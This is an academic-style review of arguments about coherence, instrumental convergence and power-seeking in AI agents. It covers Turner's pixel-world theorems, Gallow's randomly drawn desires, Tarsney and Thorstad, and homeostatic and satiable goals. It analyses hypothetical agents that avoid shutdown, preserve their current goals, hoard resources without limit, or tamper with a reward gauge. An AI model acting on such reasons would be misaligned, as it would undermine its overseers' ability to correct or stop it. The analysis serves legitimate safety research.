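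Evidence about what an agent would have done in other circumstances can narrow the possibilities further. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent appears to have cyclic preferences, but it might instead want a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it got everything it wanted for three pence.

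To test this, we could give the agent a banana at time 3 and offer it a carrot for a penny. An agent that wants only an apple at that time should refuse, whereas one with cyclic preferences should accept. If the agent is a program, we can restore a saved copy and rerun the same moment with a different offer, which is impossible with a person. We could also tilt the floor under the twitching robot, or put a charger beside it. If its pattern of twitches never changes, it probably isn't trying to keep its balance or recharge.

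Such trials can refute any particular goal that makes predictions, but not Shah's construction, which starts from the whole policy and so already includes what the agent would do after every possible history. However many trials we run, we can build a U that fits them all. We would reject it because it predicted nothing before we ran the trials.

### A pressure on agents that already have goals

Grace accepts that every policy maximises some utility function but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence might make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that would make it look coherent.

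She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. From outside, the cars look the same, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually because the couple inside has a conflict to resolve. Similarly, a creature that twitches because its aims conflict has a reason to change, whatever utility function an observer might write down for its twitching.

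Her more realistic example is an assistant program buying a gym membership for its user:

- It offers to pay $5 a week for membership.
- It upgrades to $7 a week, to add morning classes.
- It accepts a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program's goal is for the user to have both a good membership and money, it has a reason to make its trade-offs consistent. Its developers have the same reason to fix the inconsistency, and competition may favour programs without it.

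Grace expects such corrections to keep agents' preferences close to what they were. A creature that inconsistently values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of purchases, as Shah's construction would allow. It will probably also pursue its aims more effectively, because it no longer wastes effort working against itself. Grace therefore thinks coherence pushes agents at least weakly towards goal-directed behaviour.

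Bales gives several reasons to doubt that the push towards coherence is strong. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because exploitation is rare or voting has other benefits. Making an agent fully coherent also takes effort that might be better used elsewhere, such as in improving its understanding of the stock market.

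An agent may not want a more coherent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that consistently prefers A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse.

Grace acknowledges that the strength of the pressure is unknown, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument is still a good answer to the claim that coherence tells us nothing about behaviour. But it applies only to agents with something like preferences, so it can't show that a system will have goals.

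The pressure also gives no reason to expect satiation to disappear. Grace says that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no conflict to resolve. The same is true of the traveller who wants one trip a year. But pressure could come from someone else. If an AI trades fifteen blue balls for a red one because it is Tuesday, and its owner would never trade thirteen, the owner has a reason to change the AI.

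### What has to be assumed about goals

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, examines the coherence argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as cognitively capable as humans, will act as an expected utility maximiser. The argument assumes that agents who violate any of the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited, and that AGI will not be exploitable. Its conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what AGI will do. Bales rejects all three claims.

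The first claim fails, in his view, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even a tiny risk of some bad outcome. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, since the penny buys a slightly lower risk. The second claim fails because the drawbacks of full protection against exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. Separately, Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps too.

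His objection to the third would apply even if the other two were true. Expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities, and if we can choose both freely, we can fit any behaviour. Shah's construction shows this for utilities, and we have the same freedom with beliefs. For example, we could say that the twitching robot wants world peace and is certain that each twitch brings peace closer. So if we learned only that an AGI maximises expected utility, we could infer nothing about what it will do.

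Bales proposes to restrict the utility functions and beliefs we may attribute to an AGI, but the restrictions have to be realistic. If AGI comes from descendants of current methods, studying today's systems might reveal what kinds of goals those methods produce. More abstractly, we might expect simple utility functions, because they are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. For beliefs, we might assume that an AGI's probabilities roughly follow the evidence.

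The original argument was appealing partly because it seemed to predict the behaviour of AGI from almost no assumptions. Once we have to supply information about the AGI's goals, that information may be more useful for prediction than the mathematics. Bales partly agrees, but he recommends keeping expected utility and using it alongside other models, including game theory, informal ideas about goal-directedness, and a theory from cognitive science that treats minds as systems for predicting their own inputs.

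If we assume only that the traveller has some utility function over histories, we can't rule out anything she does. Suppose, though, that she also likes money, cares about where she lives and how many trips she has taken this year, and doesn't care how she books. She may still go to Paris, come back and refuse to go again. But she can't turn down a return ticket at £250 and then, with nothing else changed, buy one at £300. Bales suggests that for AGI the most important assumptions may be how widely its goals apply and how easily it can satisfy them, since these affect whether it has reason to gather resources and protect itself.

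## A four-pixel world: which histories an agent cares about and whether it seeks control

Whether an agent has a reason to keep control of its surroundings can depend on what its goal refers to. The AI researcher Alex Turner showed this with a picture of four pixels, each black or white. The pixels all start black, and the agent makes 50 moves. On each move it chooses a pixel, that pixel changes colour, and the agent sees the new picture.

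If the agent starts with pixel 1, the picture freezes with pixel 1 white and the others black. The agent can keep choosing pixels for its other 49 moves, but its choices no longer change what it sees. If it starts with pixel 2, it can influence the picture until the end. Turner asks which of these two first moves would be better for most goals.

### Counting shuffled goals

There are infinitely many utility functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner takes any utility function, permutes (shuffles) its values among the possible histories in every way, and counts how many of the resulting functions favour each move.

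Suppose the agent makes two moves and cares only about the pictures it sees. Starting with pixel 1 leads to one history, because the picture then stays frozen. Starting with pixel 2 leads to four, one for each pixel the agent could flip next. There are 120 ways to assign the utilities 1 to 5 to these five histories. In 24 of them, the frozen history has the highest utility, so pixel 1 is the better start. In the other 96, a history that starts with pixel 2 has the highest utility, so 4/5 of the permuted utility functions favour keeping control.

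Any five different values give the same fraction. If some values are equal, the agent may be indifferent between the two moves, so in general at least 4/5 of the permutations make pixel 2 at least as good as pixel 1. With N histories after pixel 2 and one after pixel 1, the fraction is at least N/(N + 1).

Control matters to these agents only because it gives them more histories to choose from. An agent's favourite history is more likely to be one of the four than the frozen one.

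Chess programs show a similar tendency, which programmers call the Beal effect. Even a program that scores positions at random wins more often when it looks further ahead. Positions with many legal moves offer more chances of a high random score, so the program tends to keep its pieces mobile, and mobility is useful in real chess too.

### Pictures, moves and final states

Over the full 50 moves there is still only one frozen history, but 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹, begin with pixel 2. For an agent that cares about its observation history, all but a minute fraction of permutations therefore favour pixel 2 or leave the agent indifferent. Even if starting with pixel 1 left the agent able to flip two of the pixels, and so to produce 2⁴⁹ histories (about 6 × 10¹⁴), starting with pixel 2 would still give it about 6 × 10¹⁴ times as many.

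The tendency disappears if the agent's utility also depends on its moves. In the two-move version, an agent that starts with pixel 1 can still choose any of the four pixels next. It sees the same picture whatever it chooses. But choosing pixel 3 and choosing pixel 4 now count as different histories, so each first move leads to four histories.

Suppose we pair each history that begins with pixel 1 with one that begins with pixel 2, and swap the utilities within each pair. This turns every utility function that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so equal numbers of permutations favour each move. The same argument works for 50 moves, with about 3 × 10²⁹ histories beginning with each of the two pixels.

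Rewards that depend only on the current state give a result in between. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) had already proved theorems for this setting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In the pixel version, the last picture stays in place forever and the agent maximises its average reward over time, so only the final state matters. Starting with pixel 1 leads to a single final state, which Turner labels "dead", while starting with pixel 2 can lead to any of 16 pictures. So for at least 16/17 of the permuted reward functions, about 94 per cent, starting with pixel 2 is at least as good as starting with pixel 1.

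(Strictly, 50 single flips from an all-black start can only produce the eight pictures with an even number of white pixels, which would make the fraction 8/9. Turner's figure of 16 is right if the agent may skip a move.)

| What the agent cares about | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Permutations for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
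| All the pictures it sees | 1 | 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The pictures and its own moves | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | No tendency either way |

The tendency to keep control becomes much stronger when the goal can depend on earlier pictures, but disappears when it can also depend on moves. A frozen agent can no longer choose which pictures appear, so counting earlier pictures adds possible histories only for the agent that kept control. The frozen agent can still choose its moves as freely as before, so once moves count, both agents have the same number of possible histories.

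This result describes the collection of utility functions as a whole. An agent that cares only about pictures still has the same reason to avoid pixel 1, and its utility function belongs to the larger collection. But shuffling that function's values among action-observation histories will usually give different values to "pixel 1, then pixel 3" and "pixel 1, then pixel 4", although the two look identical. Utility functions that depend on moves in this way vastly outnumber those that ignore them. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot also depends on moves, since it rewards the robot for whatever it does.

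The equal count also assumes that an agent without influence can still make choices, which a switched-off robot cannot do. If starting with pixel 1 ended the agent's choices along with its influence, only one action-observation history would follow, and nearly all permutations would favour pixel 2 again.

### Writing the moves into the picture

Turner adds a caveat about the distinction between the last two rows of the table. If a corner of the display shows the agent its previous move, the observation history contains every move the agent has made. A utility function over observations can then express any preference that one over actions and observations can, and the tendency to keep control disappears for both.

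The small addition of a log in the corner of the display matters so much because most of the utility functions in the count now depend on that corner, though the rest of the world stays the same. An agent that ignores the corner still has its old reason to keep control. The log is unusual in that it must keep recording the agent's choices after they have stopped affecting anything else. A security camera would not do this for a robot that had blown up, but a recorder inside a sealed box could do it for a robot shut in the box.

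Whether the count is informative about real agents therefore depends on which goals they are likely to have. No real agent could store a separate value for every 50-move history, so real goals are probably simpler. It is hard to say how much this changes the odds, because "make the picture all white" requires control, while the equally simple goal "always choose pixel 1" leads into the trap.

### Variety, stillness and a single sight

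Tastes such as boredom have much more structure than a shuffled table. The four simple agents here are illustrations and do not come from Turner's work. The table shows the highest total each can reach after either first move.

| What the agent counts | Best total after pixel 1 | Best total after pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different pictures it sees | 1 | 16 |
| Changes in its own choice of pixel | 49 | 49 |
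| Whether it ever sees an all-white picture | 0 | 1 |
| Moves that leave the picture unchanged | 49 | 0 |

The agent that values different pictures always gains from keeping control on its first move, and 16 moves are enough for it to see every picture. A learner with the count bonus of 1/√N has a reason to keep control for longer, because the bonus for a repeated picture shrinks but never reaches zero. Over 50 moves, it can earn a total bonus of about 37.6 by cycling through all the pictures, compared with about 12.8 from seeing one frozen picture.

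This reason depends on the agent having to produce the variety itself. Suppose that starting with pixel 1 made the display show random pictures, like the noisy TV. The agent would then see about 15.4 of the 16 pictures on average without any control. It would still do slightly better by starting with pixel 2, but it might not be willing to give up much for that improvement.

The second agent likes to vary what it does and doesn't care what it sees. It can alternate between two pixels whether or not the picture responds, so it has no reason to prefer either start. Similarly, the drinker who counted changes between tea and coffee wouldn't care whether the drinks arrived if only the choices mattered, but a drinker who wants to taste the difference has to get the drinks they choose.

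The third agent needs control for four moves, long enough to turn every pixel white. After that, all continuations are equally good, so it would not mind if the picture froze. If all it wanted was to see the frozen picture, in which only pixel 1 is white, it would be indifferent to keeping control from the start, because it could see that picture immediately by choosing pixel 1 or keep control and reach it in three moves.

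The fourth agent wants things to stay as they are. An agent in control has to change something on every move, so this agent does best by giving up control immediately. Like the seeker of new pictures, it judges each picture by what came before, but it makes the opposite choice. So we can't predict whether an agent will seek control just from knowing that its preferences depend on history.

### Randomly drawn desires

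Counting permutations is one way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead draws the goals at random. Gallow, a philosopher, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete course of events, to show how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. We know nothing about these numbers, which Gallow expresses in three assumptions:

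- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well.
- For each world, the number is as likely to be above this expected level by any given amount as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

Gallow mostly considers worlds that include a record of which act Sia chose. Sia may therefore care about its own acts as well as their results, just like an agent with a utility function over action-observation histories.

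In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant. But with three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Averaging over several possible outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, which makes the act less likely to be the best.

For example, suppose one act is sure to lead to a single outcome, and two others are fair coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. If we draw the values of all five outcomes from the same bell curve, Sia chooses the sure outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. It is also about 37 per cent likely to rank the sure outcome last.

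Sia's second bias is towards preserving its present desires, because changed desires might lead it to choose something it now likes less. The third is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days, and each day can either take the prize or wait. Four of the five prizes require waiting on the first day, so Sia waits with probability 4/5. This is the same fraction as in the two-move pixel world, for the same reason. It doesn't matter here whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day while predicting its later choices, but in other cases the size of the bias may depend on this.

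A bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds. There are then eleven plans, since Sia can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Ten of the eleven start with roulette. If Sia were equally likely to choose each plan, it would very probably play. (Roulette also leaves more to chance, which makes it somewhat less attractive.)

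Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive improvement, which Bostrom listed as convergent means. An agent also doesn't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take a lot of time and probably fail. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

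### Does counting whole plans hide the value of early control?

In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a critic objected with the example of an agent that has a million steps and could improve its technology early on to have larger effects on the world later. The critic expected most agents with randomly drawn desires to do this, because they could use the extra control whatever they wanted.

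Gallow replied that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Two biases also have opposite effects in such cases. If an early act gives Sia more choices later, more plans begin with that act, so Sia is more likely to choose one of them. But these plans may be less predictable, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the critic's example.

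The critic answered by comparing two plans, one that makes only small changes to the world and one that first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. The critic accepted that each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but pointed out that the best plan of all might nearly always begin by improving technology, even though any two particular plans are evenly matched.

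The pixel world shows that the critic is right about the logic. For an agent that cares only about pictures, half of the permutations rank the frozen history above any given history that begins with pixel 2, and half rank it below. But the best history almost always begins with pixel 2, because so many histories do.

The critic responded to Gallow's point about the two biases by saying that neither need be present. Even if we removed chance from the example and gave the agent the same number of possible moves with or without the technology, the larger changes would still be an advantage.

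This answer works only if we also give up Gallow's assumption that Sia's liking for each world is independent of its liking for the others. Under that assumption, if every sequence of moves leads to a different world, each first move is equally likely to begin the best plan. The same symmetry removed the tendency to keep control when moves counted. Better technology becomes an advantage if Sia values similar worlds similarly, as others in the discussion thought it probably would.

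Suppose an agent on a straight road has ten moves and wants to finish as close as possible to its favourite spot. It can walk one metre per move, or spend its first move fetching a bicycle and then ride up to ten metres per move. It can get ten metres away on foot or 90 by bicycle. If its favourite spot is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 metres, the bicycle gets it closer nine times out of ten. This agent cares only about where it ends up, and it prefers to finish closer to its favourite spot even when it can't reach it. Both features are common in human goals, but they are extra assumptions about the agent. Gallow defended independence as the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, and asked its critics to propose something better.

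### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney assumes less about unknown goals. Shuffling an agent's utilities among outcomes must not make them more or less likely, no range of utilities may be impossible, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. He measures an agent's power by which lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about, and proves four results about choices between two positions, A and B:

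| How the positions compare | What an agent with unknown goals will do |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | It is more likely to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries, with room to adjust each one in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
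| A offers all of B's lotteries with room to adjust each one, after relabelling the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A |

"Room to adjust" means that the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Money might provide this if it helped with every possible goal. Tarsney thinks survival usually fits one of the first two rows, on the idealised assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and so let happen whatever would have happened without it.

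The pixel world fits the third row if the agent cares only about pictures. Starting with pixel 2 rules out the frozen history, so neither of the first two rows applies. But we can swap the labels of the frozen history and any history that begins with pixel 2. If the agent also cares about its moves, the histories available after each start are relabelled copies of each other, so both starts give the agent equal power.

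Many positions cannot be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with one terrible outcome worth 0 and nine good ones worth 1, prefers the first position, where ruling out the terrible outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers the second position, where making the good outcome more likely gives it 1/4, compared with 1/9 in the first.

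Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. We would also need to know something about how satisfied they are with most outcomes. The ranking problem matters less if an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent may still not seek it if doing so has downsides or if the agent already expects to do well. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power.

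He also considers agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power will not seek it, so once such preferences are allowed, no choice is certain. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, and the agent may still be more likely than not to choose power. Suppose the results of having control are worth 2 to an agent, and the act of taking control is equally likely to be worth −3, −1, 1 or 3 to it. The total is positive in three of the four cases.

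This doesn't contradict Turner's result, because Tarsney adds preferences about actions to a goal that already concerns outcomes, while Turner's shuffled utilities over action-observation histories include no such goal.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Even a strong tendency to keep options open would not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Thorstad separates the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue things like power from the claim that they would pursue them far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. The argument for existential risk needs the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Many people want more money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

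Thorstad examines the theorems of Turner and colleagues in detail. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. In either room it can move between states, but shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Most permutations of the rewards therefore favour entering a room. Turner and colleagues measure a position's power roughly by the average reward an agent could expect to collect from there across the goals it might have. They conjecture that agents will often seek power in this sense by accumulating resources at the expense of others.

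Thorstad replies that this sort of power is also useful for saving whales or helping humanity. An agent could also have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a reason to disempower anyone. A reason to avoid shutdown would explain why people might find it hard to stop an agent that already had a catastrophic aim, but proponents of the argument still have to show that the agent would have such an aim.

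He also objects that the counting argument can support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. In the pixel world, we could let pixel 1 cut the agent off from the main picture and give it a private one with nine pixels. The agent would then have 9⁴⁹ possible histories instead of one, far more than the 4⁴⁹ available to an agent that kept control of the main picture.

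If agents really would choose Dreamland, offering it to them would be an easy way to keep them out of trouble. One might object that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy with this reply, but it means that we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting states, because we also have to know which differences between them it cares about. For example, the private picture is no use to an agent that wants to change the main one.

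Thorstad also doubts that permutations can be used to predict how an agent will turn out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations under which he would commit a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent system whose training is reasonably good, though possibly far from perfect.

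This objection is convincing against treating the fraction of permutations as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe values. Training might favour goals about the outside world, which would make control more useful than the equal count suggests, or it might produce a strong aversion to taking control.

Turner now thinks the pixel example is mathematically correct but irrelevant to AI alignment in practice. Real AI systems do not follow optimal policies, and in his view the rewards developers use in training are not the goals of the resulting systems. A 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli removes the first problem by showing that a decision-maker can tend to seek power without choosing optimally. It only needs to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Their result still concerns what happens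 under most settings, so predicting a particular system's behaviour requires evidence about the settings its training produced.

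## An agent that can have enough: satiable goals and the drive for resources

An agent that wants as much of something as possible can always use more resources. Hunger, by contrast, goes away once an animal has eaten. An AI with goals like hunger might take what it needed and then stop, but that depends on what it can have enough of. Someone who has eaten enough today may not have enough in the larder for next week, and even with a full larder they may worry that mice will eat the food.

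### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model an animal that learns by trial and error and whose rewards come from its bodily needs. Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In the model, each quantity has an ideal level, its set point. The animal's drive D measures how far its present levels are from their set points:

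D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the levels by k, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

reward = D(h) − D(h + k)

Take a single quantity, stored energy, with a set point of 10. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from 10. An animal that starts at 4 and gains 2 from each meal has the following run, ignoring the energy it burns between meals:

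| Meal | Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

For the homeostatic animal, the first meal is worth five times as much as the third, and the fourth makes it worse off. In the satiation model of Baucells and Sarin, by contrast, another portion always adds something, however little. The homeostatic animal's past affects its preferences only through its present energy level. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the problem in this way, using a stock to record the distance from the set point. Expected utility then depends on the stock plus whatever the agent collects later.

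Since food is worth more to a hungry animal, it might seem that the animal could earn extra reward by starving itself before each feast. Discounting prevents this. Falling from 10 to 4 costs 36, and eating back up to 10 earns 36. If the feast comes one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, the round trip yields −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6. Without discounting it would yield 0, and the animal would have no reason to avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximising total reward is the same as minimising total discounted drive. In discrete steps, the total reward is

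D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where γ is the discount factor and D₀, D₁ and so on are the drives at successive steps. The starting drive is fixed, so the animal can raise the total only by lowering the later drives.

An animal like this may act before it lacks anything. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which researchers injected animals with alcohol daily after a distinctive cue. The alcohol initially lowered their body temperature, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response.

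The agent also dislikes risk. Staying at an energy level of 10 leaves the drive at 0, while a coin toss between 8 and 12 has the same average but always leaves a drive of 4. So an agent that has eaten enough can still have reasons to prepare for tomorrow and make its food supply more reliable.

### A store of food

The next example is an illustration and does not come from Keramati and Gutkin. An agent wants ten units of food and no more. Having at least ten is worth 1 to it and having fewer is worth 0, so its expected utility is simply its chance of having ten. It has gathered ten units, but some might spoil, which leaves a chance of 0.95. It can build extra stores as insurance, and each one costs 0.01 in effort:

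| Extra stores | Chance of having ten units | Gain from the latest store | Expected utility after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

If effort carries no penalty, both stores are worth having. With a penalty of 0.01 for each store, only the first is. The agent never wants to eat an eleventh unit, but it has a reason to own one, because an agent that wants only a limited amount can still want to be more certain of having it.

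How far this demand goes depends on the cost of each store and on how quickly further stores reduce the risk. The chance of going short is 0.01 after one store and 0.005 after two. Each later store might halve the risk again, or the risk might fall in proportion to the number of stores, to a third of 0.01 after three, a quarter after four and so on. Both patterns fit the table above, but they lead to very different numbers when effort is cheap:

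| Effort cost per store | Stores built if each later one halves the risk | Stores built if the risk is 0.01 divided by their number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 100 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom makes the same argument about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. In a later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he explains that this happens because a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

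Bostrom limits his claim about unlimited acquisition to cases where the agent gives up nothing relevant to acquire more. But he expects a technologically mature AI to have to give up far less. Once it could build a self-copying spacecraft, launching just one might be enough to start collecting resources across much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about one small region, such as its home planet, could use those resources to calculate better plans for that region and to defend it. In terms of the food stores, such an AI would be near the bottom of the second table. Bostrom adds that agents without this technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may often find that acquiring more is not worth the investment.

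A designer might respond by making surplus stores undesirable in themselves, just as surplus energy is bad for the homeostatic animal. An agent that wanted to own exactly ten units would have no reason to acquire an eleventh. But it would still be slightly unsure of its count, so it might want better scales and more computers to check it, and the target of ten units would not limit how much it checked. *Superintelligence* allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation or its goal also penalises plans with very wide effects on the world.

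Animals don't keep checking forever that they are full, perhaps because their rewards depend on a signal. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals could press a key for water. The animals learned to press it when the water arrived by mouth, but not when a tube carried the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet when other groups received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total, whichever way it came. Keramati and Gutkin infer that taste provides a quick estimate of how much a drink will help, while satiation depends on what the body actually absorbs. They attribute the appeal of saccharin, a sweetener with no calories, to errors in this estimate. An AI that wanted only a gauge to read "full" would also have less to check, but it could satisfy itself by tampering with the gauge.

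### Effort, other needs and tomorrow's hunger

Effort limits how much certainty an agent seeks only if the agent prefers to avoid effort. An agent whose goal is only to have enough food has no reason to avoid working all night or using up its neighbours' timber. But the goal itself can limit checking when checking puts the food at risk. If opening a store to count the food has a 0.001 chance of letting in mice that ruin it, the agent should stop counting once another count would reduce the risk of failure by less than 0.001. Work can also create new needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) simulates an agent that has to regulate muscle fatigue and tiredness as well as its levels of two resources.

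Other unmet needs can also make a resource worth less. In the energy example, the third meal is worth 4 to an animal that needs nothing else. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the formula gives a drive of √(2⁴ + 4⁴) = 16.5 before the meal and 16 after it, so the same meal is worth only about 0.5. A thirsty agent would therefore look for water before seeking a second food store. Keramati and Gutkin note similar effects in animals, where a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarise Pihlakas's argument that giving AI systems several limited goals would make them safer, because each goal would then matter less and justify less extreme action.

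This argument works best for resources that serve one need. Money and electricity can serve nearly every need, so an agent with more needs may want more of both.

An agent has a stronger reason to acquire resources when its needs recur, because having enough today does not meet tomorrow's need. Suppose the agent needs ten units every day for a year, and that a store lasts all year. The second store raises the chance of a full meal each day from 0.99 to 0.995, which adds about 1.8 full meals over the year. If each meal is worth 1, this gain far exceeds the 0.01 that the agent gives up once to build the store, whereas the gain from a single day, 0.005, does not. The second store matters more if the agent cares about never missing a meal. If the risks are independent each day, it raises the chance of getting through the year without a shortage from about 3 per cent to 16 per cent. An agent with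 recurring needs also has to survive to meet them.

### Agents that don't maximise

Each of these agents chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term, instead accepts any option that is good enough. A satisficer that requires a 98 per cent chance of having its ten units rejects having no extra store and accepts having one, but it also accepts two or fifty. If it considers the easiest plans first, it builds one store and stops. If it picks at random from all the acceptable plans, it may well build more than it needs. A satisficer with a high threshold can also build more than a maximiser that loses utility for each store it builds. If each store after the first halves the risk, a satisficer that requires a 99.9 per cent chance needs five stores, while a maximiser that loses 0.01 in utility per store builds only one.

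In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result about other ways of choosing. Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. If we shuffle three different utilities among these endings, as in the pixel world, a maximiser goes right in four of the six arrangements.

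The theorem replaces utilities with any settings that affect a decision. Suppose that every setting that makes an agent favour one group of outcomes, A, can be shuffled in n ways into settings that make it favour another group, B, and that these shuffles never produce the same setting twice. Then, among the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to several rules:

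- An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two thirds of the time, whatever its settings.
- An agent that follows an arbitrary number from 1 to 6, and goes left only if the number is 1, survives under five settings out of six.
- A learner in another game has five possible first moves. It tries them out, estimates their rewards and then picks the one that seems best. For any reward function, at least four times as many of its shuffled versions make the learner favour the other four moves over "down" as the reverse.
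- A stubborn agent that always goes left dies under every setting. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because no change of settings can redirect it.

Satisficing makes little difference to such counts, as a small example shows. Suppose three endings, one of which is death, are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer chooses at random between the two worth at least 5. In four of the six possible orders it has an even chance of dying, and in the other two it always survives. Averaged over all six, it dies one third of the time, exactly as a maximiser does. Any rule that depends only on the utilities, and not on which ending has which utility, must give the same average, because each ending has each utility equally often across the six orders.

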